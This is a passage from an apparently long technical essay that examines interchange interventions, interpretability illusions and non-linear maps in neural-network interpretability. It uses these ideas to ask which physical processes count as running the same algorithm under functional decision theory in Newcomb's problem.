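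Further tests make it unlikely that the search just memorised its examples. A rotation learned with the prices 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 with those prices and 0.95 with 2.51 and 5.51. Scores were still 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text before the question, and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions.

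Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some of the resulting alignments scored as high as 69 per cent, slightly above the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer. But their scores dropped to zero on every further test, so a high score on the original examples alone would have been weak evidence.

On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best score for the two-boundary algorithm was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was using the same internal mechanism on these questions and narrowly missing the right answer. They acknowledge that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an algorithm is the only correct description, and that a failed search wouldn't prove a variable is absent. The search considers only rotations, so it could miss a variable that the network stores in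 a more complicated way. More flexible maps risk finding variables that the network doesn't have, since under some assumptions they can fit any algorithm.

### Can a swap create the variable it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a more serious objection, which applies even to perfect scores. They describe a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three neurons:

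h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Now suppose an experimenter copies the sum h₁ + h₂ from a source run and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ alone, which is a distributed swap along one direction. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the results are:

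| What the experimenter swaps | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| the sum h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the network output the source value for any two inputs, so both have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. But the second works by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never takes in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a dormant pathway and the apparent success an "interpretability illusion". In their view, the swap creates a variable instead of finding one that the network uses.

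They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". This requires information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and others had already found that attention heads, which carry information between words, write this information into the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. They had found no significant contribution from the MLP layers, which process each word's state separately.

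Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the eighth MLP layer and another in the residual stream. They then removed from each direction the part that the layer's output weights ignore, and swapped again:

| What they swapped | Fall in the log-odds of the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
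| the same without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Each swap was meant to make the model choose the wrong name, and a fall of more than 100 per cent means that it favoured that name on average. The first two rows show that swapping every neuron in the MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while swapping one direction within the layer removed almost half of the model's preference for it. That direction's effect mostly disappeared without the ignored part, as the dormant-pathway account predicts. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a genuine representation of the position.

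Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They repeated the GPT-2 experiment and obtained similar accuracies, about 4 per cent for the MLP direction and 70 per cent for the residual stream. They regard the 4 per cent result as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the log-odds measure can show a large effect when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half but the prediction stays the same.

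Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the prediction. Both points are fair. For a typical sentence, the model gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1 over the wrong one, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a large shift, but the right name is still the more likely output, so a researcher relying on interchange intervention accuracy would not have mistaken the MLP direction for a working variable.

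In their reply, Wu and colleagues also apply Makelov and colleagues' test to h₃ in the tiny network. Removing the part of the h₃ direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the neuron that carries the signal. But they use the remainder at its reduced length, and Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of length 1. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues wrongly expect rescaling to make the loss larger.

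The test still doesn't help in this network, because the suspicious direction leaves a remainder that points the same way and so passes too. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial here, since rotating the three neurons exchanges the directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate components.

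In a second experiment, on facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and found the same effect. The reply objects that a direction learned from a single pair only has to match a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that it would probably fail on any other pair. This is a good reason to distrust those directions, but the objection does not apply to the tiny network, where the suspicious swap works for every pair of inputs.

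### States that the network never enters by itself

The dispute is about what an experiment can establish by putting a network into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping coordinates between points in almost any region will eventually produce a point outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which each coordinate varies independently of the others. The hand-built equality network avoids the problem for a similar reason, because every combination of states of its two groups occurs on some input.

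Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real models, including the search that Wu and colleagues had used on Alpaca. Each method produced states that differed from natural states by more than natural states differed from one another.

They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because a divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, for instance if only the sign of a quantity matters and the swap preserves it. A divergence is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The third unit is 0 for every natural input of either class. An experimenter takes a class B state and adds the average difference between the classes, and the network now answers "A". But for one of the two class B inputs, only the third unit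 is active after this change, so the network reaches the expected answer by a pathway that no class A input uses.

The same intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value that can push the answer to a third class, C. Natural states never give C when this value is below 1, but the altered state gives C whenever the value is above 0.75. Experimenters who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters report how far their interventions diverge from natural states and repeat them in different contexts.

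The proposed remedy averages, for each swap, natural states that already have the variable values the swap should produce. While learning a rotation, the search is penalised if the swapped state is far from this average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the rotation with this penalty alone. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points must be moved to turn it into the other. The distance was 0.032 with the usual training and 0.007 with the penalty. Accuracy was almost perfect in both cases, at 0.997 and 0.9988, so the difference in divergence could not be detected from accuracy alone. Rotations trained with the penalty were more accurate when transferred to classes they had not learned from, and divergence in training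 accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

These results come from small artificial networks. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence does not guarantee that a swap avoids every hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. High accuracy therefore supports a claim about a network's normal operation only if the swapped states resemble states the network reaches by itself, or if there is another reason to think the differences don't matter.

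### When a network holds the same quantity twice

A swap can also mislead if the network stores a quantity in more than one place. Suppose two neurons hold the same bit, and the network answers "yes" if either is 1. If both are 1 and an experimenter copies a 0 into one of them, the answer stays "yes". If both are 0 and the experimenter copies a 1 into one of them, the answer changes to "yes". The neuron therefore appears to do nothing in the first case and to control the answer in the second. If the network instead averages two copies of a number, swapping one gives a result halfway between the base and the source.

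Makelov and colleagues mention duplicated features and the possibility of a backup component, which is normally inactive and takes over when another component changes. In either case, a failed swap does not show that the neurons lack the quantity.

Copies can also cancel. The reply by Wu and colleagues observes that the tiny network follows the pattern x − x + x. If we write a for h₁ + h₂, b for h₁ − h₂ and c for h₃, all three equal x on every input, and the output is y = a − b + c. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

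| Quantities swapped | y |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| c | 5 |
| b | −3 |
| a and b | 1 |
| a and c | 9 |
| a, b and c | 5 |

Swapping a alone is the suspicious swap described earlier, and swapping c alone is the one that everybody accepts. Each passes the test perfectly, but swapping both gives 9. So the two successful swaps do not show that a and c control the output independently, and an experimenter who tested each alone would not notice the problem.

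The dormant neuron h₂ is half the difference between a and b, so "a dormant pathway" and "two copies that cancel" describe the same network. Wu and colleagues regard this as a real case of a network implementing the copying algorithm in two ways. Makelov and colleagues doubt that this explains their results in language models, because cancelling copies would then have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

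Low scores for separate components are also hard to interpret. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in the eighth layer scored above 0 per cent for the name's position. The two heads that earlier work had found important scored less than 20 per cent together, and the score approached its maximum only with all the heads. A score that counts only changed predictions can't distinguish a head that carries none of the signal from one that carries too little to change the prediction alone.

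The effect of a swap also depends on when the network copies a value. In Alpaca, the price checks appear at one position in the text around the tenth layer, and later layers copy them to the final position. A swap before the copying changes both positions, while a later swap changes only one. If the network computes two copies separately from the input, there is no earlier copy to swap, so the experimenter has to change both together.

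Putting both copies in one group does this automatically. A swap then takes the whole group from a source run in which the copies agree. The rule for building the map also assigns no high-level value to a state in which they disagree, because no input produces such a state.

The two devices in Newcomb's problem are separate copies of this kind, since each computes f(x) from the question x. If A and P form one group, the rule gives a value to the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), provided that some question produces each, but gives none to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every interchange intervention on the group is then a joint intervention, so the test never covers the state produced by the single-instance intervention that earns the agent 1,001,000 dollars.

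## What makes a physical process a run of a given algorithm

Putting A and P in one group assumes that both devices run f. We stipulated that they do, but an agent that reasons about its output "wherever f runs" needs a way to tell which physical processes run f. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instantiations of a function vary together in the scenarios that a functional decision theorist imagines. When they apply this to an agent and its twin, they say that the two have the same algorithm. But two machines can compute the same function by different algorithms, so it matters whether the theory requires the same function or the same algorithm.

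### Function, algorithm and program text

Consider two ways to sort a list of three numbers. Selection sort finds the smallest number, swaps it into the first position, and then does the same with the rest of the list. Counting sort tallies how often each number occurs and writes the numbers out in order, each as often as the tally says. Given the list 3, 1, 2, they work as follows:

| Stage | Selection sort | Counting sort |
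|---|---|---|
| input | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| halfway | 1, 3, 2 | one 1, one 2, one 3 |
| output | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Counting sort and selection sort return the same list for every input, so they compute the same function. An intervention halfway through shows that they are different algorithms. Changing counting sort's tally of 2s from one to two makes it write 1, 2, 2, 3. No change to selection sort's halfway list can produce this four-number output, because that list always has three positions.

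Program text doesn't reliably identify an algorithm or the function it computes. Two programmers can write selection sort with different variable names, which gives two texts for one algorithm. The same text can also compute different functions. For example, 7/2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3.

In Newcomb's problem, it seems enough for the predictor's device to compute the same function f as the agent's device, even by a different method. But the two devices must agree on more than the one input x they actually receive. If f(x) is 1, a broken device that always prints 1 agrees with the agent's device without predicting anything. Saying that a device computes f is a claim about what it would output for every input it could receive, including inputs it never receives.

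Whether two machines follow the same algorithm also depends on how much detail we include. A selection sort that starts with the largest number and one that starts with the smallest are the same if we describe only inputs and outputs, but different if we describe every step. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that defining an algorithm without specifying a level of detail leads to pathological definitions of equivalence. They therefore speak of an "interpretation" at a chosen level, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

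Their test can compare two networks without describing either algorithm. It makes a variant of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal states are more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

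Sun and Toneva tested this on solutions whose algorithms they knew. A network receives ten numbers and must decide whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. They hand-coded six solutions, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The method therefore separates algorithms that compute the same function. It also separates the four sorting solutions from one another, although they share a general approach, so somebody still has to decide how similar two processes must be to count as the same.

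### The triviality argument

Sun and Toneva limit how they compare internal states. If an observer may label a system's states in any way, almost any system runs almost any algorithm. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used arguments of this kind against simple theories of what it takes to implement a computation.

Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. Label these temperatures "3, 1, 2", "1, 3, 2" and "1, 2, 3". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the steps of selection sort. A different labelling makes the same warming a run of counting sort, or of the agent's decision procedure f. If such labellings were legitimate, "wherever f runs" would include nearly everything.

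David Chalmers replied that an implementation must match the algorithm's causal structure, not just one sequence of its states. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Chalmers divides each computational state into components and requires a part of the physical system to realise each one. The parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise.

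The rock fails this test. No three of its parts correspond to the three positions in the list, and nothing we could do to it would both count as entering 2, 3, 1 instead of 3, 1, 2 and lead to the right steps afterwards. The broken device also fails, because it would still print 1 for a question where f gives 0.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's idea exact. Their account applies to causal models, so anyone who claims that a brain or a calculator runs an algorithm must first describe that system with variables and equations. The system implements the algorithm if the algorithm, also written as a causal model, is an abstraction-under-translation of that description. This means that a permitted change of variables, followed by the usual grouping, turns the description into the algorithm's model. The account includes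 Chalmers's counterfactual requirement because the two models must agree under interventions as well as in normal operation.

The definition leaves open which changes of variables are permitted, and a theorem published in the same year shows how much this matters.

### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider a neural network and an algorithm that solve the same task. They permit any one-to-one change of variables within each layer, and require the models to agree under interchange interventions. They make five assumptions:

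- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, they prove that every such algorithm is an abstraction of every such network.

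Each input produces a distinct state in a layer, so a map can identify the input x from that state and re-describe the state as a pair (v, x), where v is the value the algorithm's variable takes on x. An experimenter can then replace v with a value v′ copied from another run. If v′ equals v, the network stays in its normal state and gives the right answer because it solves the task. If v′ differs from v, the pair (v′, x) does not correspond to any input, so the map can assign it any unused state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Such states exist by the third assumption. The map therefore works like a large look-up table that already contains the answers to the swaps.

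When the maps are this unrestricted, a network that sorts lists implements both selection sort and counting sort, whatever happens inside it. To implement an algorithm, a network then only has to compute the same function and be large enough.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They used hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither, and compared rotations with more flexible neural-network maps. With rotations, scores fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would normally suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible maps, scores were almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights.

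They repeated this with Pythia, a family of language models, on the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded which of the two names is repeated as the giver. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task when trained. The largest began to learn it at about training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. A linear map scored close to that only once the model was fully trained.

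These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also fall short of it, because every kind of map scored about 50 per cent for an algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task. Sutter and colleagues think their map networks were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise that the required maps were hard to learn, which is true of this algorithm but not of the others.

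### Restricting the maps

One response is to permit only simple maps, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues note that their result does not arise for linear maps, and they recommend these to researchers who have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. This restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, which is often what researchers want to find out. There is evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

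A linear map can also mislead by joining a direction that merely records something about the input to an unrelated direction that controls the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proves that such a map exists whenever a network has two such directions and its states are well enough separated along them. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations.

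A simplified case with two-digit addition shows the mechanism. Suppose a layer of a network holds two numbers. One is t, the tens digit of the answer. The other is d, which is 1 if adding the units digits requires carrying a one and 0 otherwise. Later layers print t and ignore d, so changing d alone has no effect. Now describe the layer by d and t − d instead, which is a linear change of variables, and swap d between two sums:

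| | d | t − d | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| base: 27 + 64 = 91 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| source: 18 + 11 = 29 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| base with d from the source | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The network now outputs 81, as an algorithm with a "carry" variable would with that variable set to 0. After the swap, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of sums below 100, although the part of the network that prints the answer never uses d.

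*Parasite Features* reports a case like this in the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Rotations alone did not reveal a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions did. Deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent, plus or minus 0.13. This is good evidence that the model hardly needs those dimensions to add, though other components may have compensated for the loss. The same record of the carry could also be linked to changes other than 10 in the answer, which no sensible addition algorithm would make.

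The researchers also used the same kind of map in another language model to build a deliberately absurd case, in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. For the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb. In the two spurious cases, the separating and controlling directions were at right angles. Checking this angle may help identify spurious cases, but two unrelated directions need not be at right angles.

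Geiger, Harding and Icard respond differently to the problem of free maps. They are inclined to accept that a system implements an algorithm under any one-to-one change of variables, because such a map lets someone control the system in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to compare arrows. A map that fits only the examples used to find it gives no basis for such a prediction.

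The experiments partly support this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the linear maps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in ways that a spurious map would not handle.

For decision theory, it matters whether we restrict what counts as an implementation or only what counts as a good explanation. A scientist can grant that a network implements many algorithms and then choose the most informative one. But a functional decision theorist has to decide which processes would change if f(x) changed, and every process that counts as running f affects the expected payoff. So functional decision theory needs some further restriction on the permissive definition of implementation.

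### Two calculators that read a symbol differently

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this difficulty to object to the theory. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is physically the same, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer and runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation.

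MacAskill argues that no fact beyond these interpretations determines which algorithm a physical process runs. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the simulation's output, and so would the advice to take one box or two.

We can test this on the two devices. Suppose the predictor's device prints P = 1 − f(x) instead of f(x). The payoff then depends on how the predictor's machinery responds to the printed digit:

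| f(x) | A | P | Payoff if a printed 0 fills the box | Payoff if a printed 1 fills the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

An agent that treats both outputs as depending on f(x) should take only the opaque box if a 0 fills it, and both boxes if a 1 fills it. The wiring determines the answer, however anyone interprets the digit. Anyone who knows one output can work out the other, whether we say that the predictor's device runs f in reversed notation or runs a different function, 1 − f.

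This reply works for the calculators, as long as the theory lets the agent trace the consequences of f(x) into processes that compute something different but related. An abstraction easily handles the reversed digit by mapping a printed 0 to the value 1. But MacAskill anticipates this kind of reply and says that the same indeterminacy affects any account of when one process's output depends on another's in the required way.

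MacAskill's stronger argument is that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many algorithms at once because many mappings are available. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, which is irrelevant to the choice between boxes. Chalmers's requirement makes such a coincidence unlikely, since the economy would have to respond as f does even to inputs it has not received. If the mappings are completely unrestricted, however, the theorem about neural networks gives reason to expect many unwanted matches. MacAskill's objection therefore has force against a theory that does not restrict the mappings, and Yudkowsky and Soares state no restriction.

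A restriction would still have to separate the processes that run f from those that do not. MacAskill points out that a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor does not run f, so on the most natural reading functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. He then imagines a series of cases in which the process that fills the box becomes steadily more like a simulation of the agent. At some point a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds very implausible.

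Soares defends the theory in *notes on can you control the past* by distinguishing a whole person from the decision procedure inside that person. The procedure, unlike the person, may have an instance in the past, in the predictor's simulation, and Soares holds that the procedure controls what follows each of its instances. This answers the complaint that nobody can control a box that was filled yesterday, but not MacAskill's objection, because we still need to identify the same procedure in a human brain and in a machine.

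### Replacing one program inside another

Perhaps we could avoid physical mappings by describing the whole situation as a program. To find out what would happen if f(x) were 0, we would replace f(x) with 0 wherever it occurs in the program and run the result.

Let F() be a program that returns f(x), and suppose it returns 1. With both devices included, the payoff program is

W() = 1,000,000·F() + 1,000·(1 − F())

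which returns 1,000,000. Replacing both calls to F() with 0 gives 1,000, the same result as the joint intervention.

The difficulty is that the predictor's code may not look like the agent's. A rule that replaces only exact copies of F() would miss a predictor that computes f with different variable names. One might therefore allow any rewriting of W() that returns the same value before making the replacement. But this permits far too much. If a is the value that F() returns, and W′() is W() with each call to F() replaced by some differently written program that also returns a, consider

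C() = W′() + k·(F() − a)

Since F() returns a, the second term is 0 and C() returns the same value as W() for any k. But if we replace F() with a constant c, the result is W′() + k·(c − a). Here a is 1 and c is 0, so the result is 1,000,000 − k:

| k | Supposed payoff if f(x) were 0 |
|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| −1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| −5,000,000 | 6,000,000 |

The first value of k gives the result of the joint intervention, and the third gives the result of the single-instance intervention. By choosing k, we can make taking both boxes appear to pay any amount. This is a form of the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. If we can prove that F() returns 1, we can prove that "F() returns 0" implies any payoff.

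A stricter rule keeps W() as written and replaces every part that provably returns the same value as F(). This prevents us from adding the extra term, and if nothing in a program is equivalent to F(), the program stays unchanged. But F() takes no input and returns 1, so the number 1 is equivalent to it. The rule therefore also replaces the 1 in the payoff program's expression (1 − F()) with 0. The payoff for taking both boxes is then 1,000,000·0 + 1,000·(0 − 0) = 0, instead of 1,000.

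We can avoid this by comparing functions over all questions. If f returns 0 for some question, it is not equivalent to a function that always returns 1. But this comparison would exclude a predictor whose program correctly works out f(x) for this question by a shortcut that fails on others. Comparing program texts would exclude even more predictors, and comparing only the values returned for this question would include too many.

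All these rules also assume that the world is already divided into subprograms. The Game of Life is a simple artificial world made of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. People have built working computers out of patterns of these cells. Suppose two such computers both run f. The program for the whole world is the rule for a single cell, repeated across the grid, and it contains no subprogram for f.

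To show that the grid computes f, we have to say which cells at which times represent the question and the answer, and check that changing the question would change the answer as f requires. This is the same implementation test, with a variable for each cell at each moment. The map would also have to be partial, since a few stray live cells can stop one of these computers from computing anything.

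An agent that reasons about the consequences of f(x) in a world like the Game of Life has to recognise f in the patterns of cells, whether it replaces programs or intervenes on a node in a graph. A defender of functional decision theory can therefore fairly say that the rules for replacing programs did not create this problem.

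## Merging two separate runs of one algorithm into one variable

An agent that could recognise every run of f would still need to know whether one variable can represent all of them. The example of the two devices isolates this issue because we stipulate that both run f on the same question x. No published paper seems to have applied the definitions of causal abstraction to functional decision theory, but this example is small enough to check by hand.

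This difficulty is familiar to people who build causal frameworks. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant says his main issue with the existing theory of causal inference is that it does not work well with abstraction. He gives an example from decision theory, in which one agent simulates another and a modeller wants to put several copies of the same structure into one graph.

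### The merged model

The low-level model L is the one from Newcomb's problem with two devices:

A = f(x), P = f(x), B = P, W = 1,000,000·B + 1,000·(1 − A)

The proposed high-level model H replaces the two printouts with F:

F = f(x), B = F, W = 1,000,000·B + 1,000·(1 − F)

The map τ copies B and W and computes F from A and P. We assume that f returns 1 for some questions and 0 for others.

H has to keep the box, B, because dropping it would cause a failure that has nothing to do with merging the devices. Without B, setting the box to full would still allow every combination of F and W, so this would translate into the empty intervention. But filling a box that would have been empty changes the payoff.

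The payoff depends on the settings of the two devices, written as (A, P). It is $1,000 at (0, 0), $1,000,000 at (1, 1), $1,001,000 at (0, 1) and nothing at (1, 0).

In any given context, H produces exactly one result for each high-level intervention. So if two low-level interventions translate to the same high-level intervention but lead to different payoffs in the same context, H must be wrong about at least one of them, whatever its equations are.

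### Two, three and four values

F should be 0 when both devices print 0 and 1 when both print 1. A total map must also give F a value at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), which leaves four possibilities. The table lists the payoffs that each map puts under one value of F, and the single-instance interventions that the derived map ω_τ translates into "do nothing":

| Map | Payoffs under F = 0 | Payoffs under F = 1 | Counted as doing nothing |
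|---|---|---|---|
| F = A | 1,000 and 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 and 0 | P ← 0, P ← 1 |
| F = P | 1,000 and 0 | 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 | A ← 0, A ← 1 |
| F = 1 if both print 1 | 1,000, 1,001,000 and 0 | 1,000,000 | A ← 1, P ← 1 |
| F = 1 if either prints 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000, 1,001,000 and 0 | A ← 0, P ← 0 |

Under the map F = A, setting the devices to (0, 0) and setting them to (0, 1) both translate into F ← 0. One of these settings leaves the opaque box empty and the other fills it, so H cannot be right about both. This is an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol.

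The last column shows a second failure. To translate P ← 0 under the map F = A, we collect every low-level state in which P is 0. These states include both values of F, combined with every value of B and W, so P ← 0 translates to the empty intervention. H must therefore predict the same outcome with and without P ← 0. But when f(x) is 1, the box is full and the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars without the intervention, while after P ← 0 the box is empty and the agent gets nothing.

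The other maps fail for the same reasons. Under F = P, setting the agent's device counts as doing nothing, although it can change the payoff by 1,000 dollars. Under the "both" map, A ← 1 counts as doing nothing, although it costs the agent 1,000 dollars when f(x) is 0. Under the "either" map, A ← 0 counts as doing nothing, although it earns the agent 1,000 dollars when f(x) is 1. So no total map with two values makes H a strong τ-abstraction of L. Beckers and Halpern require a constructive abstraction to be strong, so H is not constructive in their sense either.

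Adding a third value of F, "mismatch", for the two settings in which the devices disagree solves only part of the problem. F = 0 and F = 1 then cover one setting each, but "mismatch" covers both (0, 1), which pays 1,001,000, and (1, 0), which pays 0. Any other map with three values has the same problem, because it must also group two of the four settings together, and all four have different payoffs.

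The abstraction succeeds if F has four values. Let F be the pair (A, P), let the box depend on the second part of the pair, and let the payoff depend on the box and the first part. Each value of F then corresponds to exactly one setting of the devices, and H is both a strong and a constructive abstraction of L.

However, F is now just the pair of printouts. It also doesn't help the agent choose. H correctly predicts that changing F from (1, 1) to (0, 0) loses $999,000 and that changing it from (1, 1) to (0, 1) gains $1,000. The decision theorists already agreed on both figures but disagree about which change represents the agent's choice.

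### Two ways to keep F at two values

A modeller who wants a two-valued F can restrict the allowed interventions. Suppose the only allowed interventions on the devices are the joint ones, which set both printouts to 0 or both to 1, and suppose anyone may also set B and W. We can then compare the two models line by line:

| Context | Intervention on L | Box and payoff in L | Translation | Box and payoff in H |
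|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | none | full, 1,000,000 | none | full, 1,000,000 |
| f(x) = 0 | none | empty, 1,000 | none | empty, 1,000 |
| any | (A, P) ← (1, 1) | full, 1,000,000 | F ← 1 | full, 1,000,000 |
| any | (A, P) ← (0, 0) | empty, 1,000 | F ← 0 | empty, 1,000 |

The models still agree when somebody also sets the box or the payoff, because A, P and F are equal in every line and both models use the same equation for W. H is therefore a τ-abstraction of L. Any of the four maps works, because they differ only on settings that the devices never reach.

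H pairs an intervention on one variable with an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern objected to a similar pairing in their example of two models with the same variables, where τ left every state unchanged. Here the pairing comes from the derived map ω_τ, which translates the intervention that makes both devices print 1 into F ← 1, because τ maps the states in which both print 1 to exactly the high-level states in which F is 1.

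The other way to keep F at two values is to use a partial map, which *Causal Abstraction* permits. F is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and undefined at the other two settings. The devices always agree when nobody interferes, and setting B or W doesn't make them disagree. So every intervention that has a translation leads to a state where F is defined, and the comparison above shows that the models match. H is then a constructive abstraction of L in the 2025 sense.

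Two rules produce this result. The partial map excludes (0, 1) and (1, 0) only as settings of both devices at once. The 2025 definition excludes the interventions A ← 0 and P ← 0 because it translates only interventions that set all or none of the variables in a group. With a total map, the second rule would still exclude A ← 0, but the abstraction would fail on interventions that set the two devices to different values.

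The table collects the verdicts. The first two rows apply equally to exact transformation, uniform transformation and τ-abstraction, and "2018" and "2025" refer to the definitions in the papers by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues:

| Definition | Interventions on the devices that the models must match | F is 0 or 1 | F is 0, 1 or "mismatch" | F is the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact, uniform, τ-abstraction | none and joint | holds | holds | holds |
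| exact, uniform, τ-abstraction | none, joint, and A alone | fails | fails | fails |
| strong; constructive (2018) | all that have a translation | fails | fails | holds |
| constructive (2025), total map | all settings of the pair | fails | fails | holds |
| constructive (2025), partial map | joint only | holds | not applicable | not applicable |

Even the four-valued F fails in the second row. Setting only A to 0 makes the pair (0, 0) for some questions and (0, 1) for others. Setting F gives the pair the same value for every question, so no setting of F can reproduce this.

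Restricting the allowed interventions is legitimate, and Beckers and Halpern do it themselves to keep their model of kinetic and potential energy. But with this restriction, H cannot be used to predict what happens when only the agent's device changes, which is the intervention a causal decision theorist uses to evaluate a choice. H therefore does not contradict the causal theorist's calculation that switching A alone gains 1,000 dollars.

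### A two-valued model with the opposite advice

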